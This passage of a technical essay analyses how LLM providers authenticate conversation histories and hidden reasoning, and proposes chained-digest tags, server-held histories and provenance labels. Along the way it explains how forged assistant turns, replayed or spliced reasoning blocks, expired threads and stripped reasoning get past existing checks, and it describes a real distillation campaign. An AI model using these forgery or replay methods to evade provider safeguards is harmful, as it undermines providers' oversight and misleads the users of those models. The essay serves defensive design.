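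Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the paper's co-authors, gives the best public account of OpenAI's and Google's fixes in a single sentence of a companion post with the same title. He attributes the improvement largely to stricter validation, such as hashing session information into the block so that it verifies only in the original conversation and for the model that produced it.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, every Claude model can still use blocks from Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families. Tying each block to a single model therefore can't be what stopped the extraction of those models' reasoning.

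Anthropic has documented stricter rules for its newer models in detail. The most important is the prefix check. A thinking block now passes only if everything before it (the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message) is the same as when the model produced it. Some models' blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show how the company phased these rules in, one model launch at a time:

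| Launch in 2026 | Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check | Blocks restricted to one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Created since 31 August | No |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Created since 31 August | No |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | Created since 31 August | Yes |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | Created since 31 August | Yes |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |

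The API's response depends on which rule a request breaks. If the earlier conversation has changed, the API returns a 400 error, unless the customer has set it to drop the affected blocks. If a block comes from the wrong account, or from a model whose reasoning the current one can't use, the API drops the block and answers anyway. On Fable 5.1, if an older account sends a block that fails the prefix check, the block still reaches the model unchanged. Anthropic will report the mismatch to customers who ask, so that they can find the edits in their own software before the rule applies to them.

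According to Anthropic, the error message for a changed conversation usually identifies what changed, down to the first message that differs. A single digest of the whole conversation couldn't support this, because a mismatch would show only that something was different. Either the block carries separate digests for the earlier messages or Anthropic keeps some record of them on its servers. If the digests are in the block, Anthropic already has a stateless way to check individual messages in a returned history.

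However, Anthropic built the check to prevent distillation, according to its support article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the technical page. Distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning, and changing the earlier conversation is a common way to get at that reasoning. The article also justifies the account restriction on privacy grounds, since a leaked transcript shouldn't expose the reasoning inside it. It doesn't mention invented or altered answers as a threat to the model.

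### Answers and tool calls

As far as their documentation shows, none of the three providers authenticates the visible answer. In Anthropic's format, text and tool calls have their own blocks, separate from the reasoning and without a `signature` field. The newer models skip the reasoning when a request is simple, so there may be no thinking block either. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, for example, the answer "Canberra" could easily come back with nothing signed. OpenAI's knock-knock joke example shows that its API accepts an assistant turn that a person made up.

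Google comes closest to authenticating tool calls, because it requires a signature on some of them. But Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes an exemption for function calls that the API didn't generate, such as those in a history from another company's model. The developer puts a fixed placeholder where the signature would go, and the API skips the check. Google Cloud calls this a last resort because it makes the model perform worse, but any customer can use it, so a function call in the history may not have come from Gemini. Anthropic also accepts turns from other companies' models, as plain text and tool calls.

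Anthropic's prefix check gives visible text some indirect protection. Suppose Claude reasons before both answers in the conversation about Australia. By the third request, the history contains a thinking block, "Canberra", the follow-up question, a second thinking block and a population figure. The second block depends on everything before it, so it fails the check if someone changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in this history.

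A change made one request earlier, however, passes the check under the rule as Anthropic documents it. The history then has only the first thinking block, which comes before the altered word and depends only on the original question. Claude then produces its second block in a conversation that already contains "Sydney", so that block is consistent with the forgery from then on. The check can therefore detect a change to an older answer, but never a change to the most recent one.

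A forger can also avoid the check by removing the reasoning. When a conversation fails the check, Anthropic's documented remedies include removing the affected reasoning blocks or all reasoning blocks from the history, and both leave the altered text in place. This makes sense as a measure against distillation, because nobody can extract reasoning from a request that doesn't contain it. But it fails as a defence against forgery, because the model then answers from the altered history. The forger loses only the model's earlier reasoning, which may well have contradicted the forged answer.

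Anthropic does protect two kinds of text besides the reasoning. Several of its newer models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. Each update arrives as its own thinking block, with the full note in the `signature` field and a readable summary if the customer wants one. Since 14 September, customers can also ask the API to replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic signs the resulting block, and the client sends it in place of the messages it summarises. These are small exceptions, but progress updates are already messages for people to read, and the client sends them back to the server in authenticated form. Final answers could in principle work the same way.

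Text from several Claude models also carries a watermark, and some of the image, video and audio files they produce carry Content Credentials, an industry format for signed records of a file's origin. Neither can replace a tag on an assistant turn. Text watermarks are usually statistical patterns in word choice, and a one-word answer like "Canberra" is too short to contain one.

### Prefill

Some providers use a cruder method than signing to limit what clients can write in the model's name. They refuse prefill, where the client supplies the start of the model's response. Anthropic refuses it for models after Claude 4.5 and for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the older models still accept prefill, but only with thinking turned off.

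Few Claude models still accept a prefilled answer. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August and scheduled the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November, which leaves Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The newest model in the small, cheap Haiku line allowed prefill until October, when Haiku 5.5 came out without it. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that every Gemini model they tested accepted prefill. Their list of models that accept it includes none of OpenAI's GPT models.

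A ban on prefill is simple to enforce because the server only has to check the role of the last message and needs no keys or tags. But this check can't distinguish text the model wrote from text someone invented, so the ban blocks both. A developer whose answer hit the length limit could once send the unfinished text back as prefill and have the model continue from the last word. With the newer models, the developer has to return the unfinished turn and add a new user message after it. If the provider had tagged the unfinished text, it could accept that text as prefill and still reject text the model didn't write.

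## Binding a tag to its conversation, account and model

A tag that covers only a message's text doesn't stop a customer from pasting a genuine reply of "Sydney" from one conversation into another. To prevent this, the tag also has to cover the conversation the reply came from.

Replay reuses an unaltered, validly tagged message where it doesn't belong. Splicing joins pieces of different conversations into one transcript, and reordering moves messages within a conversation. Deletion leaves messages out, which can change the meaning of those that remain. None of these requires a forged tag, because every assistant turn in the result is genuine.

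Attackers have already replayed reasoning blocks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the operators used several methods, including taking encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asking a model in another to decrypt it. They didn't break the encryption itself. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users.

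### The fields of a tag

A provider can add the missing context to a tag one field at a time. The simplest fields are a version number, which identifies the format the server should apply, and a key identifier, which identifies the key it should use. If the tag covers the version number, bytes tagged under one format won't verify under another.

The server also includes the account when it computes the tag. It identifies the account from the access key that arrives with the request, so the client doesn't have to send anything extra. If a message comes from someone else's account, the server computes a different tag and the check fails.

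In February 2026, OpenAI's API was already checking that the organisation recorded in encrypted reasoning matched the one making the request, and it rejected some requests from honest users. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how this affected LiteLLM, a gateway that can spread requests over several OpenAI or Azure accounts. When a follow-up request went to a different account from the first, the API rejected it. A gateway that spread its traffic evenly over four accounts would send three in four follow-ups to the wrong one. LiteLLM now adds a label to each reasoning item that identifies the original account, uses it to route the next request, and removes it before forwarding the item.

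A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got the same error without a gateway. In *Codex App*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user describes hitting a rate limit, switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key, and then being unable to resume the session. Another user replied that the only way to continue was to delete the reasoning from the saved files.

In May, OpenAI's API accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from a different account, as Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. According to Tom's Hardware, one of OpenAI's later fixes closed a path that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had an account check but didn't run it on every path to the model. An account field helps only if the server checks it against the requesting account everywhere it accepts a tag.

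The model field records which model wrote the turn. A provider can use it to reject turns from other models, which makes sense for hidden reasoning because users may find it easier to extract that reasoning from a weaker model. Visible answers contain no such secret, and people often switch models partway through a conversation, so the provider would probably do better to authenticate the model's name and accept those answers from other models too.

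A restriction on hidden reasoning must also apply to anything the provider derives from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI's August fixes stopped replay into other models but didn't cover compaction. The security firm Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol produce reasoning, compacted it with the same model, and recovered it by asking GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to repeat their input. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October.

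The conversation identifier is a random value that the server draws on the first request. The client sends it back once with each later request, and the server uses that one value to check every tag in the transcript. The server should choose the identifier, because a client that chose it could give two conversations the same one and then move turns between them. A random value is also better than a counter. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a protocol for proving to customers that a provider ran the advertised model, avoids a counter for a similar value because a counter would reveal how many requests other customers make.

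The remaining fields are the message's position in the transcript and a digest of everything before it.

### The chained digest

The provider could combine these fields as follows:

```
dᵢ = SHA-256("message" ‖ mᵢ)
h₀ = SHA-256("start" ‖ s)
hᵢ = SHA-256("link" ‖ hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)
tᵢ = HMAC(k, ⟨v, kid, acct, model, conv, i, hᵢ⟩)
```

Here *mᵢ* is the *i*-th message in canonical form, including its role but not its tag, and *dᵢ* is its digest. The string *s* is the canonical form of everything else the client sends that affects the model's input, such as the list of tools. The chained digest *hᵢ* covers *s* and the first *i* messages, because each chained digest includes the one before.

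The server computes the tag *tᵢ* only for assistant turns, using the secret key *k*, the version *v*, the key identifier *kid*, the account *acct*, the model, the conversation identifier *conv*, the position *i* and the chained digest *hᵢ*. The angle brackets stand for an encoding that preserves the boundaries between fields. Song's encoding for requests also distinguishes a missing value from an empty one, which is a sensible precaution here too.

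The message has to exclude its own tag, since otherwise the server would need the tag to compute the tag. Song avoids the same circularity by splitting each response into a core, which the chain covers, and an envelope, which holds the values added afterwards.

User messages and tool results get no tags of their own, but every later assistant tag covers them through *hᵢ*. The chained digest also includes the newest answer, which Anthropic's prefix check never covers.

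If the server checked only the last tag and let untagged turns through, someone could invent an answer, ask another question, and get a valid tag covering the forged history. The server therefore has to check every earlier assistant turn, unless it refuses to answer any transcript that contains an unverified turn.

The chained digest takes more computation than tags on single messages, because the server also has to hash the user messages and tool results. For the last request of the 200-turn session, it hashes about 1.6 megabytes instead of 0.4. At the speeds assumed earlier, hashing takes about 3 milliseconds and conversion to canonical form another 16, which together add about 0.4 per cent to a five-second turn.

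### Four strengths of binding

A provider doesn't have to use every field. The table compares four combinations. Each includes all the fields of the one above it, except that the last replaces *dᵢ*, which covers a single message, with *hᵢ*. All four include the version, key identifier and model.

| What the tag covers | Misuse it newly blocks | Legitimate change it newly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | Inventing or editing an assistant turn | Shortening an answer or removing a password from it |
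| Plus account | Copying a turn from another customer | Continuing a session under another account, or spreading it over several |
| Plus conversation and position | Copying a turn from another session, reordering turns, or deleting a message that comes before a tagged turn | Merging two sessions, or trimming old messages to save space |
| Full prefix | Rewriting a user message or tool result, or swapping turns between branches of a conversation | Updating the system prompt or tool list, or shortening an old tool result |

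In a six-message conversation, a person asks for the capital of Australia in message 1, and the model answers "Canberra" in message 2. In messages 3 and 4, the person asks for the largest city and the model answers "Sydney". In messages 5 and 6, the person asks how many people live there and the model gives a figure above five million. The client is about to send all six messages back with a new question.

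Someone could replace message 2 with a genuine "Sydney" that was also the second message in another session on the same account. Or they could instead remove message 3, so that the question about the capital is followed by "Canberra" and then "Sydney", as if the model had corrected itself. A harness might remove the same message to save space.

| What the tag covers | Tags that fail after "Sydney" replaces message 2 | Tags that fail after message 3 is gone |
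|---|---|---|
| Message only | None | None |
| Plus account | None | None |
| Plus conversation and position | Message 2 | Messages 4 and 6 |
| Full prefix | Messages 2, 4 and 6 | Messages 4 and 6 |

A tag that covers only the message text can't detect a genuine response copied from another conversation or from elsewhere in the same one. If the tag also covers the account, verification fails for a response copied from another customer, but not for one copied from the same customer's other conversations. Including the conversation identifier catches both. The tag also needs to cover the message's position, so that verification fails if someone copies message 4 into the place of message 2.

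Removing message 3 moves message 4 to position 3 and message 6 to position 5, so both fail the position check. If the server allowed trimming by requiring only that the tagged positions increase, it would also accept the misleading "correction", because 2, 4 and 6 still increase after the removal.

If each tag covers the full prefix, replacing message 2 changes *h₂* and every later digest in the chain, so all three tags fail. Removing message 3 doesn't change *h₂*, so the tag on "Canberra" remains valid.

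Binding a tag to its conversation and position gives limited protection in this example, because the tag doesn't cover the user's messages. A customer can start a conversation by asking for the largest city, receive "Sydney" as message 2, and then change message 1 to ask for the capital. The account, conversation and position still match, so the tag passes. The customer can also go back to message 3, ask for a particular sentence instead, and paste the resulting message 4 into the original conversation, since both versions of message 4 have the same conversation identifier and position. Computing the tag over the full prefix stops both tricks because the tag then covers the preceding question.

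Even binding a tag to the full prefix doesn't reveal the removal of messages from the end, because what remains is a valid shorter history. Song leaves it to the client to detect such rollbacks, which requires keeping the latest value it verified. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the ends of all a conversation's branches into one digest, and those of all an account's conversations into another, which the user and the server both sign. A missing ending changes the signed digest, but someone has to keep the latest one to notice.

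Binding a tag to the full prefix also breaks more honest software than the other options. A developer who puts today's date in the system prompt would invalidate the whole history at midnight. The separate digest *dᵢ* partly solves the problem for deletions, because a client that removes message 3 could send the 32-byte *d₃* in its place. The server could then still compute *h₄* and *h₆* and verify both answers. A forger could do the same, but the server would detect which message was missing and could treat the conversation accordingly.

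### The proposals of Panfilov and colleagues

Panfilov and colleagues proposed much of this for reasoning blocks after finding that the blocks worked outside their original context. They recommend putting user and conversation identifiers inside the authenticated envelope, so that the API can reject blocks from other accounts or sessions. They also suggest hashing the exact prompt and the preceding conversation into the MAC, and rejecting any block from a different model version. Together, these amount to full-prefix binding with a strict model check. Panfilov and colleagues warn that providers might have to redesign compaction and model switching to avoid invalidating legitimate blocks.

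Their appendix therefore proposes a looser scheme. They argue that binding every block to the complete earlier transcript would break three ordinary operations: forking a conversation, compacting it, and switching to a cheaper model partway through. Of these, only compaction inherently conflicts with the binding, because it replaces text that later tags cover. A fork keeps everything before the branching point, so the tags up to there remain valid. Switching models leaves the history unchanged and causes a failure only if the provider requires the same model throughout.

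The looser scheme keeps the user identifier, which the server compares with the account making the request, and links each block to its session and its immediate predecessor:

```
τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)
```

Panfilov and colleagues define τₙ as the reasoning in block *n* and place the resulting hash in the authenticated data of the next block. They also mix extra values, called salts, into the hashes, but don't specify the salts further. Their equation uses τ for both the reasoning and the hash, but their explanation works only if the left side is the hash.

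This falls between conversation-and-position binding and full-prefix binding on the scale of the four strengths. Suppose a provider applied the equation to the visible answers in the six-message conversation. An imported "Sydney" in message 2 would fail because it has the wrong session identifier. Message 4 would also fail because its predecessor should be "Canberra". The provider would not detect the removal of message 3, however, because the equation covers only what the model wrote. The accompanying text mentions linking user turns, and a version that included them would detect the removal.

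A link to the predecessor's content is also weaker than a link to the whole chain. Suppose an agent's 20th and 80th answers are both "Done." The 81st answer is linked to the session and to the word "Done.", so someone could remove answers 21 to 80 and the 81st would still fit after the 20th. A different salt for each block could prevent this. So could including the predecessor's own hash, as *hᵢ* and Song's chain do. Long passages of reasoning rarely repeat word for word, so the weakness matters less for the blocks Panfilov and colleagues had in mind than for short visible answers.

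The appendix also distinguishes two properties a chain might guarantee. The weaker one lets the server verify that one block came before another, even if the client has removed material in between. The stronger one requires each block to directly follow its original predecessor. Panfilov and colleagues recommend guaranteeing only the weaker property everywhere, because the stronger one would require recomputing every later hash after compaction. In the six-message example, a server checking only the weaker property would accept the apparent correction from "Canberra" to "Sydney".

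They propose a Merkle tree to get the stronger property for the parts that survive compaction. The provider hashes the blocks' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root remains. A server with that root can verify any one of 200 blocks using the block itself and eight other digests, which total 256 bytes. The provider would keep the root after old blocks are removed, so the API would no longer be strictly stateless. The provider could avoid storing the root by authenticating it with a MAC and giving it to the client to keep.

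Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that chaining doesn't stop someone from replaying an entire conversation in order. The user identifier blocks this across accounts, but the server can't forbid it within one account, because honest clients also replay the whole conversation whenever they resume a session. Chaining still makes large-scale extraction of reasoning harder, because an attacker needs the full session instead of a single captured block.

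One of their requirements, that the server never accept the same reasoning block twice, even within a session, can't work as written in a stateless API. In a 200-turn session, an honest client that keeps the full history sends the first block back 199 times, and the server would reject it the second time. The server would also need a record of every block it had accepted. A workable version would forbid the same block from appearing twice within one request, which the server can check without storing anything.

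## Storing the conversation on the provider's servers

A tag lets the server check a history that the client has kept. If the server stores the history itself, it doesn't need to check it, because the client sends only an identifier and the new message. Russinovich and Salem suggested both remedies in 2025.

### One request under server-held history

The conversation about Australia would go like this:

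1. The client asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra".
2. The server saves both messages under a random identifier, together with the account they belong to, and returns the answer and the identifier.
3. The client sends the identifier and the follow-up question about the population.
4. The server looks up the identifier and confirms that the conversation belongs to the account making the request.
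5. The server loads the two saved messages, adds the follow-up as a user message, and passes all three to the model.
6. The server saves the new answer and returns it.

If someone changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the client's files, only the text on the person's screen changes. The request in step 3 has no place for an earlier answer, so the altered word never reaches the model. The provider needs neither a canonical form nor a signing key. An intruder could still replace the identifier with that of another conversation on the same account. The model would then continue the wrong conversation, but its history would be genuine.

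A gateway can still change "Canberra" to "Sydney" in an answer on its way to the client. The server's copy stays correct, so the next answer gives Canberra's population, under half a million, which the person takes to be Sydney's. The alteration goes unnoticed unless the client compares its copy with the server's, whereas a signed history would fail the check as soon as the client sent the altered answer back.

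The protection depends on step 5, where the server must accept only user messages and tool results from the client. TanStack's *How Persistence Works (Advanced)* describes a web application framework without this restriction. If the browser sends any messages, the application's server treats them as the full history and overwrites its stored copy. It uses its own copy only if the browser sends an empty list. This makes it convenient to open the same chat on two devices, but it doesn't protect against a forger who controls the browser.

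### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic store

OpenAI offers two ways to store a conversation on its servers. In the Responses interface, the client continues from an earlier response by sending that response's identifier. The Conversations interface keeps a longer-lived record that several sessions or devices can share. Google's equivalent is the Interactions interface, which stores every request unless the customer opts out.

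Anthropic also has two. Message threads, in beta since 2 November, keep a conversation in memory for a few minutes so that agents can send smaller requests. With Claude Managed Agents, launched in April, Anthropic runs the harness as well. According to AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime*, the service records every event of a session in a log that the harness can add to but not rewrite.

| Stored mode | How long the provider keeps the conversation | Can the client supply assistant turns? |
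|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | 30 days by default | Yes |
| OpenAI Conversations | No 30-day limit | Yes |
| Google Interactions | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier | Yes, in a full history |
| Anthropic message threads | Expires 5 minutes after the last request; deleted within an hour of last use | Yes, when the thread starts |
| Claude Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes it | Probably not |

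OpenAI's stored conversations can contain text that no model generated. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a client can start a conversation with up to 20 items of its own, including assistant messages, which are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". The client can also supply records of tool calls, such as the results of a file search. MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::conversations conversation id items*, a reference for Perl programmers, lists an API call for adding items to an existing conversation.

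The Responses interface has the same gap. Sample code from OpenAI sends a history that the client assembled, with storage switched on. If that history contained an invented answer, a later request could presumably continue from it by giving its identifier. Google's interface probably allows this too, because an earlier version of Google's *Interactions API* includes a request in which the client supplies the model's answer about the largest cities in Spain.

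Anthropic's message threads begin with a complete history from the client, as Diario TI's *Anthropic prueba hilos de mensajes para acelerar agentes de larga duración* explains. Once a thread has expired, the API returns error 404 (not found) and the client has to send everything again. A forger who missed the chance to alter the first history could therefore wait five minutes for the thread to expire and then send an altered one. Anthropic built threads for speed, and on requests of 500,000 to a million tokens they cut the median wait for the first token by about 35 per cent.

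Managed Agents is the likely exception because Anthropic's harness calls Claude and records the output, while the client sends user messages as separate events. The record shows where each part of the session came from, and Anthropic already uses it to treat text differently depending on its source. Anthropic says that since 7 October, an agent's web-fetching tool opens an address only if it has appeared in certain places, such as a user message, a search result or a page the tool fetched earlier. An address that appears only in Claude's own output doesn't qualify.

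All three companies also offer stateless modes. A customer who wants to forge a transcript can use one of those, so the stored modes don't currently protect a provider from forgery by its own customers.

Stored modes can protect an honest customer. If a developer uses a stored mode and never forwards assistant turns from the browser, end users can't forge those turns, and neither can an intruder who can edit the application's saved sessions but has no access key. To protect against forgery by customers too, the provider would have to refuse client-written assistant turns in every mode, or at least mark them as unverified.

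### What storage costs

Storing chats costs little, although Russinovich and Salem expected the cost to limit this approach. A million sessions like the 200-turn one, at 1.6 megabytes each, take up 1.6 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, one copy costs $32 a month. By comparison, a single such session uses about 40 million input tokens, because the model processes the whole conversation again on every request. Those tokens cost about $4 even at the ten cents per million that Anthropic charges for cached input on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

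Storing the history on the server doesn't remove that larger cost, because the model still has to process the earlier messages. OpenAI bills for all of them even when the client sends only an identifier, and Anthropic's charges are also the same with message threads. Server storage does reduce the upload over the session, from about 159 megabytes to 1.2. Google says its *Interactions API* also reuses cached computation more often, which lowers the price.

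The obligations of storing other people's conversations are harder to meet. The provider has to protect the text, delete it on time and respond to legal demands for it. Deletion also ends the protection, because if a developer later returns to the session, the only remaining copy is the client's and the server has nothing to compare it with. Google deletes free-tier conversations after a day. Paid customers can choose 7, 14, 28 or 55 days, so a customer who picks a shorter period for privacy also shortens the time during which the server can check the history.

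Some customers can't use stored conversations. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for organisations with strict confidentiality requirements, Anthropic doesn't keep prompts or responses on disk after it answers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this arrangement excludes message threads and Managed Agents, except for a version of Managed Agents in which the customer stores the transcripts. Threads are excluded even though Anthropic holds them encrypted in memory and never writes them to disk. Neither feature is available for data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

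Zero retention also has limits. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its Fable and Mythos models, except for customers whom it authorises or who use a separate safeguards programme. It may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years under any arrangement. So the text is already stored for many customers of the most capable Claude models, though on Amazon's and Google's platforms it stays with the cloud company.

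Storage also complicates recovery from failures. If a data centre goes down, another can take over only if it has an up-to-date copy of the conversation, and a customer may have to keep its data out of that centre's region. Today's services rely on the client as a backup. Anthropic describes thread storage as best-effort and advises applications to keep every message themselves. In an OpenAI mode that holds a connection open between requests, the client has to send the full context if the server can't find an earlier response. A provider that refused client-written histories would lose this backup, whereas any server with the right key can check a signed history.

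Developers also give up some control. In a message thread, the system prompt, tools and model are fixed from the start, and Anthropic offers no way to list, read or delete threads. Google's interface restores only the inputs and outputs. The client resends the tools and system instructions each time, so either the developer or an intruder who controls the client can change them. A stored history can still be flexible. In Managed Agents, the harness can trim or summarise what the model sees while the full log stays intact.

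Finally, the customer becomes more dependent on the provider. API Evangelist (2026) argues that the more an agent relies on state its developer doesn't hold, the more the developer is building on the provider's endpoint instead of the model. Google is giving customers more reason to use its Interactions interface by launching new models and features there, although they can use it without storage if they give up background tasks. Stored formats also change, as when OpenAI replaced its server-side threads with conversations and published instructions for migrating. In *New*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer objected that the new interface had no method for listing an account's conversations, which makes it hard to move them elsewhere.

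### Comparison with signed histories

The table assumes that the server refuses client-written assistant turns under both designs and that each tag covers the full prefix.

| | Server-held history | Signed history |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The provider, and often the client as well | The client |
| What the design prevents | Any change to earlier messages | Inventing, editing or moving assistant turns, or changing what came before them |
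| Privacy | The provider holds the text for minutes, weeks or indefinitely | The provider can discard the text after each answer |
| Branching | The client continues from the identifier of an older response | The client continues from any earlier point in its own copy |
| Portability | The client needs its own copy to leave | The client has the text, but another company can't check a MAC |

Neither design necessarily detects a missing ending, because a client that can continue from an older response can leave out everything after that response. A server can prevent this by keeping one linear record per conversation, but then conversations can't branch.

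### Keeping only digests

A provider can also store a digest of each conversation and leave the text with the client. After each answer, the server computes the chained digest over the whole conversation and saves it with the account. When the client sends the full history with its next request, the server recomputes the digest through the last assistant turn and looks for it among the account's saved digests. If someone has changed "Canberra" to "Sydney", the recomputed digest won't match any of them.

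The server can verify a conversation of any length with one lookup. It saves a digest only after accepting the preceding history, so a match on the last assistant turn also verifies all the earlier ones. The client doesn't have to carry any tags, which would help with older software that discards fields it doesn't recognise.

The storage for a million 200-turn conversations depends on how many digests the server keeps:

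| What the server keeps | Per conversation | For a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1.6 MB | 1.6 TB |
| A digest for every assistant turn | 6,400 bytes | 6.4 GB |
| Only the latest digest | 32 bytes | 32 MB |

Adding account numbers, expiry dates and a database index might triple the two lower figures, to about 19 gigabytes and 96 megabytes. Either would fit in a single server's memory.

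If the server keeps only the latest digest, it can detect a history with its ending removed, which tags alone can't do. But it also rejects some honest requests. If the connection drops after the server saves the new digest but before the client receives the answer, the client retries with the shorter history, which no longer matches. Branching from an earlier turn fails for the same reason. Keeping a digest for every turn solves both problems, but the server then accepts a history with its ending removed, because it can't distinguish that from a retry or a branch. Keeping every digest is probably the better choice for an API that developers use to build agents.

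Anthropic already makes a similar comparison for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* describes cache diagnostics, a feature introduced in May that lets a client send the identifier of its previous message and learn where the new request differs from the old one. Anthropic briefly keeps a fingerprint made of cryptographic hashes and token-count estimates, but not the prompts or answers. It says the feature is compatible with zero data retention, with a qualification, but not with its HIPAA arrangement.

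This precedent suggests that some customers who refuse stored conversations would accept stored digests. However, digests kept only briefly wouldn't help a developer who resumes a coding session three weeks later, so the provider would have to keep them for much longer than cache diagnostics does. Plain digests can also leak information, because someone who stole the database could hash likely conversations, such as a standard greeting followed by "yes" or "no", and look for matches. The provider can prevent this by using HMAC with a secret key instead of a plain hash. A thief who obtained only the key still couldn't forge a history, because the forged history's digest would also have to be in the database.

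The remaining difficulty is copying digests between regions quickly enough. An agent may send its next request a fraction of a second after receiving an answer, and that request may reach a data centre that doesn't have the new digest yet. The server there can't distinguish a genuine history whose digest is late from a forged one. It would have to either query the original region, which adds a delay and fails if that region is down, or fall back on a tag that the client sent with the request.

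## What an API must specify for signed histories

The API's specification must define how the server handles an assistant turn that fails the check or has no tag, because the decision affects every customer. Someone may have forged the turn, or a developer may have written it as a sample answer.

### Four kinds of assistant turn

Today's APIs use one assistant role for text from different sources. The provider's model may have generated the text in this conversation, another company's model may have generated it before the customer switched providers, or the developer may have written it. The provider may also be unable to tell where the text came from, because the tag is missing or damaged or the key that made it no longer exists.

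If an API has a single role for all assistant messages, a provider that requires tags on them rejects sample answers and imported conversations as well as forgeries. A developer describes this problem on Google's forum in *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts*. A new Gemini model rejected the developer's three-message history because it included an earlier model response without a signature. Putting a random string in the signature field only produced a different error.

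A provider that accepts untagged turns has to trust everyone who can write to the request. *When AI Meets the Web* found eight chatbot plugins that accepted unchecked histories. Seven of them also let visitors add system messages, which carry far more authority than assistant turns.

A provenance label on each assistant message would spare the provider this choice:

| Label | How a turn gets it | What the provider knows |
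|---|---|---|
| Verified | Its tag passes the check | Its own model produced this text at this point in the conversation |
| Developer-written | The client declares it | The request contained that declaration |
| Imported | The client declares it and names the other model | The request contained that declaration |
| Unverifiable | Everything else | Nothing about the source |

The server has to assign the "verified" label itself and ignore any that the client sends. The two declared labels are much weaker, because an intruder who can edit a saved session can also add a declaration. A developer could prevent this by submitting sample answers once and having the provider tag them as developer-written.

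Alternatively, developers could authenticate their own text. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, does this for user messages. It uses the user's secret key to compute an HMAC over the user, the session, a digest of the content, a random value and the time. By default it rejects messages more than five minutes old, which would be far too strict for a conversation history.

### What to do with a turn that fails

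The provider can choose among four policies, or combine them:

| Policy | What a forger can still do | What honest customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | Stop the session | The session stops until someone repairs the history |
| Drop the turn | Delete a genuine turn by damaging its tag | The model loses context |
| Pass it on with a mark | Influence a model that ignores the mark | The model may distrust harmless text |
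| Apply stricter safety checks | Whatever the checks miss | Delay, computing costs and false alarms |

Rejecting any history that fails verification is the safest policy, but it makes honest customers depend on the provider's checking software. On 23 January 2026, Anthropic's API had elevated rates of invalid-signature errors on reasoning blocks for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors* (2026). If an answer's tag fails verification, an unattended agent can't recover by retrying, because it would send the same history again.

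Dropping mismatched blocks keeps the session going. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, when a customer chooses this for reasoning blocks, the API removes the first block that doesn't match and all the reasoning after it, and lists what it removed. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because the model may then generate many more tokens.

Dropping a visible answer does more harm. If the server dropped the answer "Canberra", the model would see a question about Australia's capital followed by "How many people live there?", and might give the population of Australia. A forger could cause this by damaging one tag. Later tags would still pass, because they cover the damaged turn's text but not its tag.

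Stricter checks could mean running a safety classifier over the history and the new answer. A failed or missing tag is a better trigger for these checks than suspicious wording. Giovanny and colleagues found that classic filters, which look for text patterns, flagged 35 to 50 per cent of harmless sessions. Defences that separated text by its source flagged none, and with these defences models adopted planted claims in at most 1.2 per cent of cases. This advantage would shrink in an API where many honest developers send untagged turns.

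The provider could also withhold risky tools when the history contains unverified turns. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a similar check that runs outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no trial removed a file outside the permitted scope. The checks are deterministic, so these results mainly show that the software worked. The checks can't judge whether a permitted action is wise. In 31 of 42 trials, a party with valid permission got the agent to delete files within the permitted scope.

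### Whether models respect a mark

Marking an unverified assistant turn and passing it to the model works only if the model gives the marked text less weight. No one seems to have published a test of a model trained to recognise a provider's mark on such turns. The nearest experiments labelled other kinds of text, with mixed results.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu asked 11 models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions. Each request came with a note that the action was authorised, either marked "UNVERIFIED" or stated as fact. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9 per cent of the actions when the note was marked and 98 per cent when it was not. But only five models responded clearly to the mark, and Mistral-7B approved everything either way. The mark also cut Llama-3.1-8B's approvals of harmless requests from 70 to 40 per cent.

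The wording of the note also mattered, as Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87 per cent of the actions when the note only attributed the claim to the requester. A label such as "imported" may therefore have little effect without a statement that nobody has verified the text.

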